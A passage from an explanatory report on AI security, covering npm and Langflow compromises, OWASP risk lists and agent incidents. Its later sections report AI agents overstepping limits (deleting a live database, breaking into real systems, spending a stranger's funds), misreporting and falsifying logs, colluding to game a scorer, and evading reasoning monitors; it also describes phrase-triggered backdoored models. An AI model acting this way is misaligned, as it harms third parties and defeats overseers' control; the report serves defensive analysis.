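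Nx's genuine releases carried signatures showing that they came from its build system. The malicious releases had no such signatures, which helped the company recognise the attack, but npm installed them anyway. Similarly, in the Trivy attack, GitHub had signed the original code changes, while the attackers' replacements were unsigned. In both cases the evidence of tampering was public, but users' systems weren't set to reject unsigned code. Advice to sign releases should therefore be paired with advice to reject unsigned ones during installation.

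The company behind Nx had regular audits for SOC 2, a widely used security certification, and required the owners of its code to review every change. Customers who asked for the certificate would have learned little about this weakness. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) reports more than 500 compromised packages across the Nx attack and two others.

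The table compares the main measures for somebody who installed each package or updated it automatically.

| Measure | LiteLLM | Nx | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code once, before adopting the package | No protection | No protection | No protection before version 1.0.16 |
| Ask the named company whether the package is theirs | No protection, as the project was genuine | No protection, as the project was genuine | Would have exposed the fake |
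| Reject unsigned releases | No help, as LiteLLM didn't yet sign its packages | Would have blocked the attack | No help, as an impostor can sign too |
| Stay on an exact earlier version | Would have blocked the attack | Would have blocked the attack | Would have stopped the copying, but left the impostor's tool in place |
| Wait three days before updating | Would have blocked the attack | Would have blocked the attack | Would only have delayed it |

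For Mara's employer, pinning exact versions and waiting a short time before each update probably gives the most protection for the effort, because one developer can set it up quickly and it works against genuine projects that have been hijacked. It has to be combined with a check on where each new tool comes from.

### What developers of AI projects report

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, searched public discussions for the problems developers usually face, because well-known attacks can't show which ones are typical. They started from 687,653 actively used models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and followed links to projects on GitHub. This gave them about 2.2 million discussions.

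Only about 1% of the discussions contained an obvious security term such as "vulnerability". The researchers labelled 723 posts by hand and trained a small language model to find security discussions that used other words. The posts it found, together with those the researchers had confirmed themselves, came to 312,868, or 14% of the total. The researchers then drew a random sample, discarded 116 posts that were not about security, and analysed the remaining 753. One researcher assigned the categories and the other two reviewed them.

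| Part of the project | Problems reported | Solutions proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Software and infrastructure | 945 | 369 |
| External packages, services and tools | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

A post can count more than once. The software total also includes 325 compatibility problems, such as crashes caused by an unsupported file type, that many people wouldn't call security issues. Even without those, models and data account for only about a fifth of the problems. Developers proposed far fewer solutions for model and data problems, and most of the model solutions were changes to prompts or filters on the output, which don't alter the model itself.

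Nguyen and colleagues conclude that OWASP's advice to vet models and data is often hard to follow because developers usually can't tell what they contain. A developer can read the line of code that postmark-mcp added, but a model file consists mostly of numbers, and reading them won't reveal how the model responds to a particular phrase. The developer may not have access to the training data.

An AI bill of materials could help by recording where a model and its data came from, how the data was processed and any known weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues think these inventories are still at an early stage as a way to record security information. An inventory also relies on what the supplier reports, so people can use it to identify a model with a known problem but not to discover a hidden one.

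The study covers only open-source projects, and the researchers selected the models in January 2025, so it provides little information about MCP servers, which few developers were using by then. Only 320 of the discussions, about 0.1%, had a link to a CVE number. Many of the others concern crashes and questions that would never qualify for one, so this figure doesn't measure the share of real vulnerabilities that CVE misses.

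### Poisoned models and data

A malicious model file can contain code that runs when somebody loads it. The problems in the study included 85 instances of unsafe file loading, with repeated warnings about Python's pickle format, which can run code. The usual suggestion was to switch to safetensors, a format that stores only data. A reviewer can check a file's format in seconds.

There is no comparably simple check for a model that somebody has trained to misbehave. Such a model may pass every test and change its behaviour only when its input contains a phrase the attacker chose. The revised government guidance recommends quarantining and testing data, which may catch crude tampering, but a tester who doesn't know the phrase has little chance of finding it.

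Official guidance covers this subject at length. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of the Australian guidance, has about three pages each on data and models and one on software. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) includes data integrity and secure training environments among its main concerns. OWASP lists poisoning separately from supply chain.

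In the documented LiteLLM, Trivy, Telnyx, Nx and postmark-mcp cases, attackers changed code, not models. Only 29 of the problems Nguyen and colleagues counted concerned data integrity. One user found malicious web addresses in a training dataset. In another case, a model inserted unrequested links that could lead to phishing sites, but the researchers connect this with badly processed data, so it may not have been an attack.

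These cases can't show that poisoned models are rare, because poisoned models may be harder to notice. Stealing email by blind copy leaves a record in a log, and the LiteLLM malware overloaded the machines it ran on. A poisoned model might give only an occasional bad answer, which its users would take for an ordinary mistake. Publishers of AI guidance also have a fair reason to focus on models and data, since general software guidance already covers packages.

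A team that reads only the AI guidance may spend weeks asking a model supplier about training data without being able to verify the answers. Meanwhile, its own build system may keep a permanent publishing key where any scanner can read it.

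## Ordinary software flaws in AI systems

An attacker doesn't have to tamper with a package if the genuine version already lets strangers in. Suppose Mara's employer builds its invoice agent with Langflow, a free tool for assembling agents from ready-made blocks, and runs it on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. If that server runs code for anyone who connects, a thief can copy the agent's passwords for the mailbox and the accounting system and use them directly, without writing a hostile invoice. Policy checks and approval steps inside the agent would never run. A read-only mailbox account would still limit the damage, because the mail service applies that restriction to anyone who has the password.

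Programmers knew about the weaknesses behind such a break-in long before language models existed:

- **Missing authentication:** a program carries out a sensitive action without checking who is asking.
- **Command injection:** a program builds a command out of text from an outsider, and part of that text runs as a command.
- **Unsafe deserialisation:** a program rebuilds an object from stored data, and hostile data makes it run code in the process.
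- **Exposed servers:** anyone on the internet can reach a service that its owner hasn't secured for public use.
- **Stolen tokens:** an attacker copies the digital pass that a program accepts in place of a password.

### Langflow's year of attacks

Before 2026, the security company VulnCheck knew of only one flaw that attackers had exploited in Langflow, which IBM now owns. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck knew of 12. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, written for VulnCheck by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists them. Six are also in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

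| Flaw | What was wrong | In CISA's catalogue since |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | No login required for a sensitive function | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Outsiders could supply code that the server ran | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | No proper check on where a request came from | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Users could get around access limits by changing an identifier | 7 July 2026 |
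| CVE-2026-0770 | The server loaded functions from an untrusted source | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Outsiders could supply code that the server ran | 4 August 2026 |

The other six include two path traversal flaws, which let an outsider reach files outside the intended folder, and another missing login. None of the 12 descriptions mentions a model or a prompt.

The first flaw on the list was in a Langflow function that checks code written by users, and strangers could make it run their own code. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that VulnCheck classified the flaw as missing authentication, while the US vulnerability database classified it as code injection. Both labels are right, but they suggest different repairs. Langflow's developers added a login, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33017*.

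In July 2026, IBM disclosed that requiring a login had not secured Langflow. According to its explanation of CVE-2026-9198, quoted by SecurityWeek, one part of Langflow issued administrator-level tokens to anyone who could reach the server, and a code-checking function, apparently the same one as in 2025, still ran whatever code it received. An attacker could get a token and use it to run code through that function. Default installations were vulnerable. If the developers had stopped the function from running untrusted code in 2025, the tokens would have been much less useful to an attacker.

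The March flaw had another cause. OSV explains that Langflow intentionally lets visitors run public projects without logging in, but that it also accepted a visitor's own version of the project, including any code in it. Reiter and colleagues point out that Langflow's makers designed it partly for sharing projects with outside users. Keeping Langflow off the internet is therefore good advice, but it conflicts with one of the product's selling points.

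IBM published the fix for CVE-2026-9198 on 17 July. Somebody released a working exploit about a week later, and CISA confirmed exploitation on 4 August. A company that waited three days before installing each update, as a precaution against malicious releases, would still have patched before the exploit was public, but one that updated once a month might not have. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told users in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* to update immediately.

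CISA's instructions are far more specific than most AI guidance. According to GCVE, a public vulnerability database, CISA required agencies to fix the March flaw by 8 April by applying the vendor's fix, or to stop using the product if there wasn't one. The deadline binds only US federal agencies, but any company could adopt it, and an auditor could check whether the company met it.

Sometimes updating the software doesn't fully fix a flaw. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes one that let strangers read files on a Langflow server, including the secret key that signs login tokens. Someone who copied the key before the update could still make valid tokens afterwards, so CrowdSec tells users to update and then replace the key. CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses send requests matching this attack in the last two weeks of August.

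### What the attackers wanted

VulnCheck put vulnerable copies of Langflow online as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks using three of the flaws. This shows that attackers are exploiting these flaws outside of tests, but 15,000 is not the number of victims, because VulnCheck left the decoys open on purpose and one attacker may return many times. Reiter and colleagues found hundreds of real Langflow servers that were still reachable and vulnerable.

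One attacker took control of a decoy eight days after it went online and later ran a program that collected passwords and keys. Another mined cryptocurrency on a decoy, switched off its security log and scanned for more targets. Both could have done the same to a server unrelated to AI. AI tools attract attackers because they often hold keys to other systems and have plenty of computing power.

Attackers then turned to another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which a researcher had reported in July 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, VulnCheck counted more than 360 attempts against its British decoys, and the attackers were again looking for secret keys.

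*Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises four more flaws that IBM announced in October. Attackers can exploit two of them without an account, and the only remedy IBM offers is updating to version 1.13.0. One of the others does involve a model. A user with few privileges can get Langflow's built-in assistant to write a component containing operating system commands and submit it. The result is conventional command execution, but this attack is possible only because Langflow added an assistant.

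The evidence for attacks on Flowise, a similar tool, is thinner. SecurityWeek reports that VulnCheck saw the first attempts to exploit CVE-2025-59528, a critical flaw, more than six months after it became public. Between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers were reachable from the internet, but nobody knew how many still ran a vulnerable version. SecurityWeek doesn't say how many of the attempts succeeded against real companies.

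### What 295 security advisories contain

Langflow's developers may have been unusually careless. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, looked at a wider range of software. They searched the security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms connected with language models, such as model names and "MCP", and found 295 advisories covering 133 packages. They judged that 84 of the packages existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, another 16 often supported such software, and the remaining 33 had little to do with it.

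Almost every advisory of this kind lists one or more weaknesses from CWE, the standard catalogue. Code injection was the most common in the 295 advisories, with 24 mentions. Unsafe deserialisation had 22, and two closely related kinds of command injection had 22 and 19. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of code weakness specific to language models. One of their examples is an unsafe deserialisation flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running models.

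That finding is partly a result of the method. The labels come from an existing catalogue, so an unfamiliar weakness would probably get the closest existing label. The study also covers only flaws reported in packages, which leaves out thefts like the one from Mara's mailbox. It does show that most flaws people report in AI packages are ones a competent reviewer of ordinary software would recognise.

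About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them. The advice to keep components up to date doesn't help in those cases, so the user has to restrict access to the package or stop using it.

The researchers then drew 100 advisories at random from the two groups of packages connected with language models. Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory as many categories from OWASP's 2025 list as they thought applied. Their agreement before discussion was a kappa of 0.76, which is good for labels that need this much judgment.

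| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 | Rank in OWASP's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | 4 |
| Excessive agency | 20 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 18 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | 2 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | 6 |
| Improper output handling | 12 | 10 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | 5 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 7 |
| System prompt leakage (now hidden context exposure) | 0 | 8 |

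GitHub's advisories cover packages that other developers install, so a flaw in one is almost by definition a flaw in somebody's supply chain. The 44% for supply chain therefore doesn't mean that attackers planted code in 44 packages. The weaknesses that most often accompanied the supply chain label were command injection and missing authentication, which look like ordinary mistakes by honest developers.

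The other large categories give a better idea of how often a model takes part in the attack. The overlaps that Shifat and colleagues publish imply that 29 of the 100 advisories were labeled as at least one of prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling. A few of the other 71 could still involve a model, for example through poisoned data, but in most of them the software was probably built for use with a model that plays no part in the attack.

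### The code defect and the path to it

Shifat and colleagues base their main argument on the 37 advisories that had several labels. They think a CWE label describes the defect in the code while the OWASP labels describe how the model exposes that defect to an attacker, so a reader needs both.

One of their examples, GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, has three OWASP labels, one for each part of the path:

1. An attacker supplies text that influences what the model asks a tool to do (prompt injection).
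2. The software doesn't properly check the values that the model has produced (improper output handling).
3. It passes them to an interface that can execute commands, which gives the model more power than it should have (excessive agency).

A label such as "command injection" describes only the end of this path. A developer could reasonably conclude from it that the flaw doesn't matter, because only the model can call the tool. The OWASP labels correct that mistake by showing that an outsider who can influence the model can influence the call.

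The code label is more useful than "prompt injection" for fixing the flaw. If the tool treats every value as plain data, hostile text can't become a command, whether it came from a model, a web form or a colleague. A developer who saw only "prompt injection" might add a filter in front of the model and leave the tool unchanged.

CWE can record somewhat more about models than Shifat and colleagues suggest. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, has an entry, CWE-1426, for software that fails to validate a model's output. Its example is a chat program that checked what users typed but not what ChatGPT returned. This led to cross-site scripting, an old flaw in which a browser runs an attacker's code as part of a trusted page. The entry records both this old flaw and its new cause. But it only helps if people use it, and it isn't among the ten most common labels in the study.

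The overlaps may also help explain why prompt injection ranked so low in OWASP's own count, which gave each record only one category. Of the 18 advisories labeled as prompt injection here, 13 also had one of the other two labels in the example, so a count that allowed only one label could have put all 13 elsewhere. This gives some support to the idea that single labels hide injections, although the figures aren't comparable because Lambros and Wilson used different categories and many more sources.

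### An early collection of incidents

Advisories describe software flaws but don't show which ones caused harm. The best early evidence on harm comes from *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, in which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected cases into a set of 32 AI security incidents. They conclude that many resulted from a failure to follow established practices in security and privacy-protecting technologies.

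Thirty-two cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, and the paper appeared in March 2024, before companies had connected many agents to email and payments. Grosse and colleagues also say that public reports omit so much about the companies and their systems that it is often unclear how an incident could have been avoided. It is therefore somewhat uncertain whether neglecting the basics was to blame in any single case, though that diagnosis fits what happened to Langflow two years later. For attacks aimed directly at a model, Grosse and colleagues suggest that controlling access to it may help, and they complain that researchers have done little work on best practices.

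### Do AI checklists distract from basic security?

Some security specialists worry that a separate list of AI risks draws attention to the model when the danger is in the software around it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes an anonymous comment from one expert: "The model is not where the vulnerability is - it is in the AI system." This expert thinks the organisation deploying a model should be responsible for securing it, because no system can be expected to secure itself. The commenter presents this as a disagreement with the consensus that developers are mainly responsible.

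Langflow supports the critics' point, because none of the ten titles in OWASP's LLM list would lead the maker of such a tool to check whether a stranger can run code without logging in. The supply chain entry helps Langflow's customers, who need to know when a component has a flaw, but not Langflow's developers. A team that read only this list could prepare carefully for hidden instructions in PDFs and still let anyone run code on its server. The "Unexpected code execution" entry in OWASP's list for agents is more relevant, but the most direct advice is in OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, which covers both access control and injection.

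The usual reply is that AI lists are supplements that leave out logins and updates because other standards already cover them. OWASP's documents refer to those standards, and Invicti reports that the 2026 appendix also maps the ten risks to CWE.

Conventional security checklists also need a supplement for AI. A conventional review of Mara's assistant would have found a working login, an up-to-date mail server and no injection flaw in the code, and the stranger would still have got the invoices. CrowdStrike, a security company, gives an organisational reason for a separate list. Engineers who train models, product teams that decide where to use them and the people who run the servers all affect the risk, so no single team's usual checklist covers it.

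This reply is convincing about the lists' purpose, but it depends on readers also having the general standards and following them. A bank probably does, but the lone developer at Mara's employer may not, and customers who ask about AI security may ask only about the ten entries. Reiter and colleagues think that new AI products can "overlook security first principles" because companies are adopting them so quickly. Such companies are the least likely to have worked through a general standard first.

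Still, nobody has shown that AI checklists cause the neglect. Shifat and colleagues studied flaws without examining what the developers had read, and a team that forgot to require a login may never have used any checklist. Testing the claim would require comparing the number of basic flaws in systems built by similar teams that did and didn't start from an AI checklist.

OWASP could reduce the risk with little effort by putting four conditions before the first entry: every function that runs code or reads private data requires a login, only the people who need the server can reach it, somebody is responsible for urgent updates, and the team knows how to replace every key. A reviewer could check all four in a day, and they address most of what went wrong with Langflow.

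### Improper output handling in last place

Improper output handling, the entry on the AI list that overlaps most with conventional security, fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares using a model's output unchecked to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because whoever controls the prompt can influence the output. The consequences it lists, such as cross-site scripting, are common flaws in ordinary websites.

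An AI security checklist could arguably rank unsafe handling of model output last. If other standards already explain how to handle untrusted text, developers only have to learn that a model's output is untrusted too, and the checklist can save its top places for problems that those standards miss.

Improper output handling appeared in 12 of the 100 advisories, which suggests it should rank higher. Poisoning, misinformation, hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses each appeared less often, yet all now rank above it. The comparison somewhat favours improper output handling, because it would naturally be reported in a package advisory, while a false answer probably would not. Even so, it is hard to see why it should rank below a risk that appeared once.

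The researchers also labelled 11 of the 12 advisories as prompt injection, excessive agency or both. Giving each case only one label may therefore hide this entry too, which would help to explain the fall. The overlap also makes the entry more useful than its rank suggests, because checking a misled model's output can stop a harmful command before it runs.

Developers can't reliably prevent prompt injection, but they have known for decades how to keep untrusted text from running as a command or as part of a web page. Mara's employer could have the invoice agent's code accept a supplier number only if it consists of digits and matches a supplier on file, and display the agent's summaries as plain text. One developer could make both changes in a few days and test them with ordinary tools. A list that ranked risks by how much protection a team gets from a week's work on each would put improper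 output handling near the top.

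## Attackers who use AI, and agents that cause harm without an attacker

OWASP wrote its LLM list for developers who have to protect an application from outsiders. The breach of Mexican government agencies in the winter of 2025–26 doesn't fit that purpose, because the attacker used language models and the attack didn't require the agencies to have any. A Replit coding agent's deletion of a database in 2025 also doesn't fit, because no outsider was involved. OWASP cites both cases in its material, so readers have to work out which of its recommendations would have helped.

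### The breach of Mexican government agencies

An unknown attacker used Claude to find weaknesses in Mexican government networks, write code to exploit them and automate the theft of data, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, published its first findings on the attack on 25 February 2026. The attacker took 150 GB, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' credentials and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so 195 million is not the number of victims.

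Gambit released its full report on 10 April. It had waited to give the affected bodies more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The first account described about a month of activity, but Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) gives the later findings that the campaign ran from late December to mid-February, reached at least nine public bodies and took over hundreds of internal systems. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* counts at least ten agencies, possibly because it includes a financial institution. It also reports that the attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help analyse the stolen data.

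These accounts all rely on Gambit, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also can't show what the attacker would have achieved without AI. Expert Insights reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI automation, which made the intrusion much faster. A skilled person might have got in without AI, but would probably have needed more time or help.

The agencies would have needed much the same defences whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's code. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, links the breach to weak credential management and weak human oversight. Fixing those problems would help in either case, as would updating servers, separating networks and raising an alarm when a large volume of data leaves the network.

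AI gives defenders less time. A company that installs security updates once a month, or reads its alerts only on Mondays, is in more danger if an attacker can do a week's work in a day. The most useful change to a checklist would therefore be shorter deadlines for installing updates and responding to alerts. Those deadlines belong in general security guidance, because they also apply to organisations that don't use AI.

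### Counts of attacks that used AI

The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), at hackingincidents.ai, listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks that the AI ran at least partly on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The tracker grades the evidence that attackers used AI. It rates 146 cases as confirmed, meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has evidence such as the provider's records. It rates the evidence in another 110 as strong, usually because a credible security firm inferred the use of AI from traces such as comments in the attacker's code. The remaining 33 are suspected, based on thin evidence such as the attacker's claim.

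The site warns that it counts published reports, which is "not the same as what happened". The total could rise because security firms and model providers are looking harder for attacks or publishing more of them. A general increase in reporting wouldn't explain why the share of attacks that the AI ran at least partly on its own rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. But firms may be more eager to publish cases in which the AI worked alone, because these attract more attention. Only about a fifth of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

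The cases also call for different defences. Several early ones are frauds in which criminals imitated an executive's voice or face, and a company can stop many of these by calling the executive back on a known number. In others, criminals stole access to a company's AI service and ran models at its expense. One entry appears to be the case in which the target was an AI trading agent, which somebody allegedly tricked out of 55.5 ether.

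### Whether an application checklist should include this misuse

OWASP considered an entry called "weaponised LLM abuse" for its 2026 list but left it out of the final ten. Voters ranked it seventeenth of 20 candidates, while it ranked eighth in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson attribute the low vote to the fact that most of these cases describe harm done with an AI system, rather than an exploitable weakness in a language model. That is plausible, but they don't report asking the voters for their reasons. The incident ranking is no more reliable, because the category included deepfakes, disinformation and probably many mislabelled software flaws. The gap between the rankings therefore seems to be mostly about what the list is for, and it is weak evidence of how much harm the misuse does.

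An entry on the list has to give developers something to do. They would learn nothing about what to change in an application from an entry on criminals' use of AI, and it would displace one that offers a fix. There is still a case for adding it, because SC Media describes the Mexican breach as among the most significant in OWASP's roundup, and a manager who has read the roundup might expect the list to cover it.

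A narrower warning would be useful, because criminals can carry out attacks through a company's application or account. If a thief copies the key that Mara's employer uses to pay for its model, the thief can run attacks at the company's expense, and the provider's records will show the company as the user. The developer can keep the key out of the code, cap spending and investigate unusual use. OWASP could add this warning to its entry on unbounded consumption, which already recommends spending caps.

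The model's provider is mainly responsible for detecting misuse. Anthropic could see the more than 1,000 prompts sent to Claude Code, while the Mexican tax authority could see only what reached its own network. Advice on spotting people who misuse models therefore belongs in guidance for providers.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. According to Help Net Security, the agent also invented thousands of fictional records.

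OWASP uses the case as its example of a rogue agent. Sotiropoulos writes in his slides that the agent invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted "Replit's production database" and then "hid it and lied about it". In Fortune's account, the data belonged to Lemkin's project, and the agent may simply not have known how to restore it. The agent produced a confession that it had panicked and ignored instructions, but a model can generate a convincing explanation that isn't the real cause.

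The code freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the system enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. OWASP's older entry on excessive agency already covered the main fault, which was that an agent doing development work could change live data.

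### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much larger. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to exploit a known software flaw. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* examines what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted the investigation for the evaluator METR, with help from Redwood Research.

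OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They organised joint projects to make the automatic scorer accept cheating. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, where they obtained data and tried to get deeper access. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, although The Decoder had described the aim as stealing the test's solutions.

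Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) adds that an unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity, and that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service.

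The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts because they were so long, and the AI was often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well the company's safeguards had worked. The report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of which control failed.

Hugging Face, like the Mexican agencies, faced a break-in by an outsider, and the advice that followed was just as conventional. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* passes on recommendations for strong authentication, lists of approved addresses and tighter limits on outgoing connections. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the case more of a containment story than an attacker story and argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome.

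### Anthropic's test incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. By September 2026 it had found four such incidents. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

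| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated third-party accounts, but stopped when it concluded that they were real |
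| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuit of a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

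Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything and its usual safeguards are on. OpenAI's later disclosures give some reason for caution because they involved more ordinary tasks. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) describes a model OpenAI asked to collect figures from a public dashboard. The model entered an organisation's internal systems, changed a setting and downloaded private tables with 147,451 rows. But it was also an unreleased research model, so the case doesn't show how often products do this.

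### What the "rogue agents" entry would have changed

Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduce OWASP's ASI10 entry with the words "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". OWASP's definition, as quoted in Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, is wider. It covers agents that depart from their intended behaviour because of misconfiguration, prompt injection, faults in the model or compromised components. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry concerns how an agent behaves once it has gone off course, whatever the cause. The entry's coverage is therefore good, since it includes both hijacked agents and agents that go wrong without an attacker.

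Velida also quotes the main measures OWASP recommends for companies: keeping logs that nobody can alter, confining agents to restricted environments with the least access they need, watching for abnormal behaviour, and having a "kill switch" that immediately disables an agent or revokes its credentials.

Restricting the agent's access would have protected Lemkin's database, but monitoring and a kill switch probably wouldn't have, because an agent can delete a database before anyone reads the alert.

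Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, and that responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A company in that position could have ticked both "monitoring" and "kill switch" on a checklist. OWASP's advice would be easier to check if it also covered who can stop the agents and which events oblige that person to do so. For example, the rule might be that if isolated agents are found communicating, every run stops until somebody has explained how they did it. Stopping in June would have prevented the July attack only if OpenAI had also closed the route the agents used before restarting.

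The logging advice also applies to this case, because agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. Investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all of these entries were small and easy to notice.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Restricting access was therefore the right measure, but someone also needed to check that it worked. A tester can do that in minutes by trying to reach an outside address before the exercise starts.

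Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests. But monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Anthropic was testing its own products and already knew what to look for, so the good results need more confirmation than the bad one. A company that monitors its agents should assess what they do without relying on the agents' explanations.

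Monitoring agents for "drift" toward a different goal, as Sotiropoulos's slides advise, is also not enough. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop it. Such monitoring might therefore have missed Claude's break-in at a real company.

A small team can follow some of this advice with little effort. Velida's health-data assistant has 12 read-only tools and its own identity, which Velida can disable without shutting down the rest of the application. Velida suggests an alert whenever the assistant makes more than five tool calls in one turn, since one to three is normal. A reviewer could check all of these measures, but somebody would still have to notice the alert and disable the identity by hand.

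### Whether the same limits serve safety and security

OWASP concludes from the Replit case that companies can't leave AI safety and AI security to separate teams when agents act on live data. As Help Net Security summarises the reasoning, an attacker who hijacked the agent through prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that allowed the accidental deletion, so containing either risk takes the same work.

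Limits on what an agent can do protect against both attacks and the agent's own mistakes. If ordinary code blocks payments to unfamiliar bank accounts, it stops the payment whether a forger deceived the invoice agent or the agent misread a number. Separating development from live data also protects against both. A company with one developer has a strong practical reason to start with these controls, because the same work covers both problems.

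Other security measures, such as filters for hostile text and designs like CaMeL that track which data came from strangers, do little when the agent's own plan is the problem. Meta's Rule of Two might even have allowed Replit's agent to run unsupervised. The agent had access to sensitive data and could change it, but if it was reading only Lemkin's instructions and code, it lacked the rule's third property, untrusted input.

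Some safety measures are weak against attackers. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. It is therefore worth stating clearly what an agent may touch, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents did. But an attacker can fake permission, as Mandiant's testers did when they persuaded a company's assistant that it was taking part in an approved exercise.

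Permissions also stop helping when the task needs broad access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model paid for a task with test currency from a stranger's account, after reasoning that the money was worthless and effectively abandoned. OpenAI said the model had substituted its own judgment about harm for the owner's permission. Cutting off internet access would have prevented both incidents, but a company can't do that when the agent needs the internet to do its job. It then depends on checks on each action and on how the model behaves.

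A team that reviews each agent's permissions separately can also miss what many agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents could use their message board with only the minimal permissions needed to install software. Each agent could have passed a least-privilege review, so the reviewer would also have had to check which services the agents shared.

Sometimes an agent is safer with one more function, a way to stop when it can't complete a task. Many of the agents that began cheating at OpenAI had impossible tasks, and the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it couldn't abort. These cases don't prove that an exit would have stopped the agents, but researchers could test this by giving agents the same impossible tasks with and without one. Mara's employer could easily let the invoice agent mark an invoice as unresolved and pass it to a person, so it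 doesn't have to keep trying until something matches.

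## How security guidance is validated

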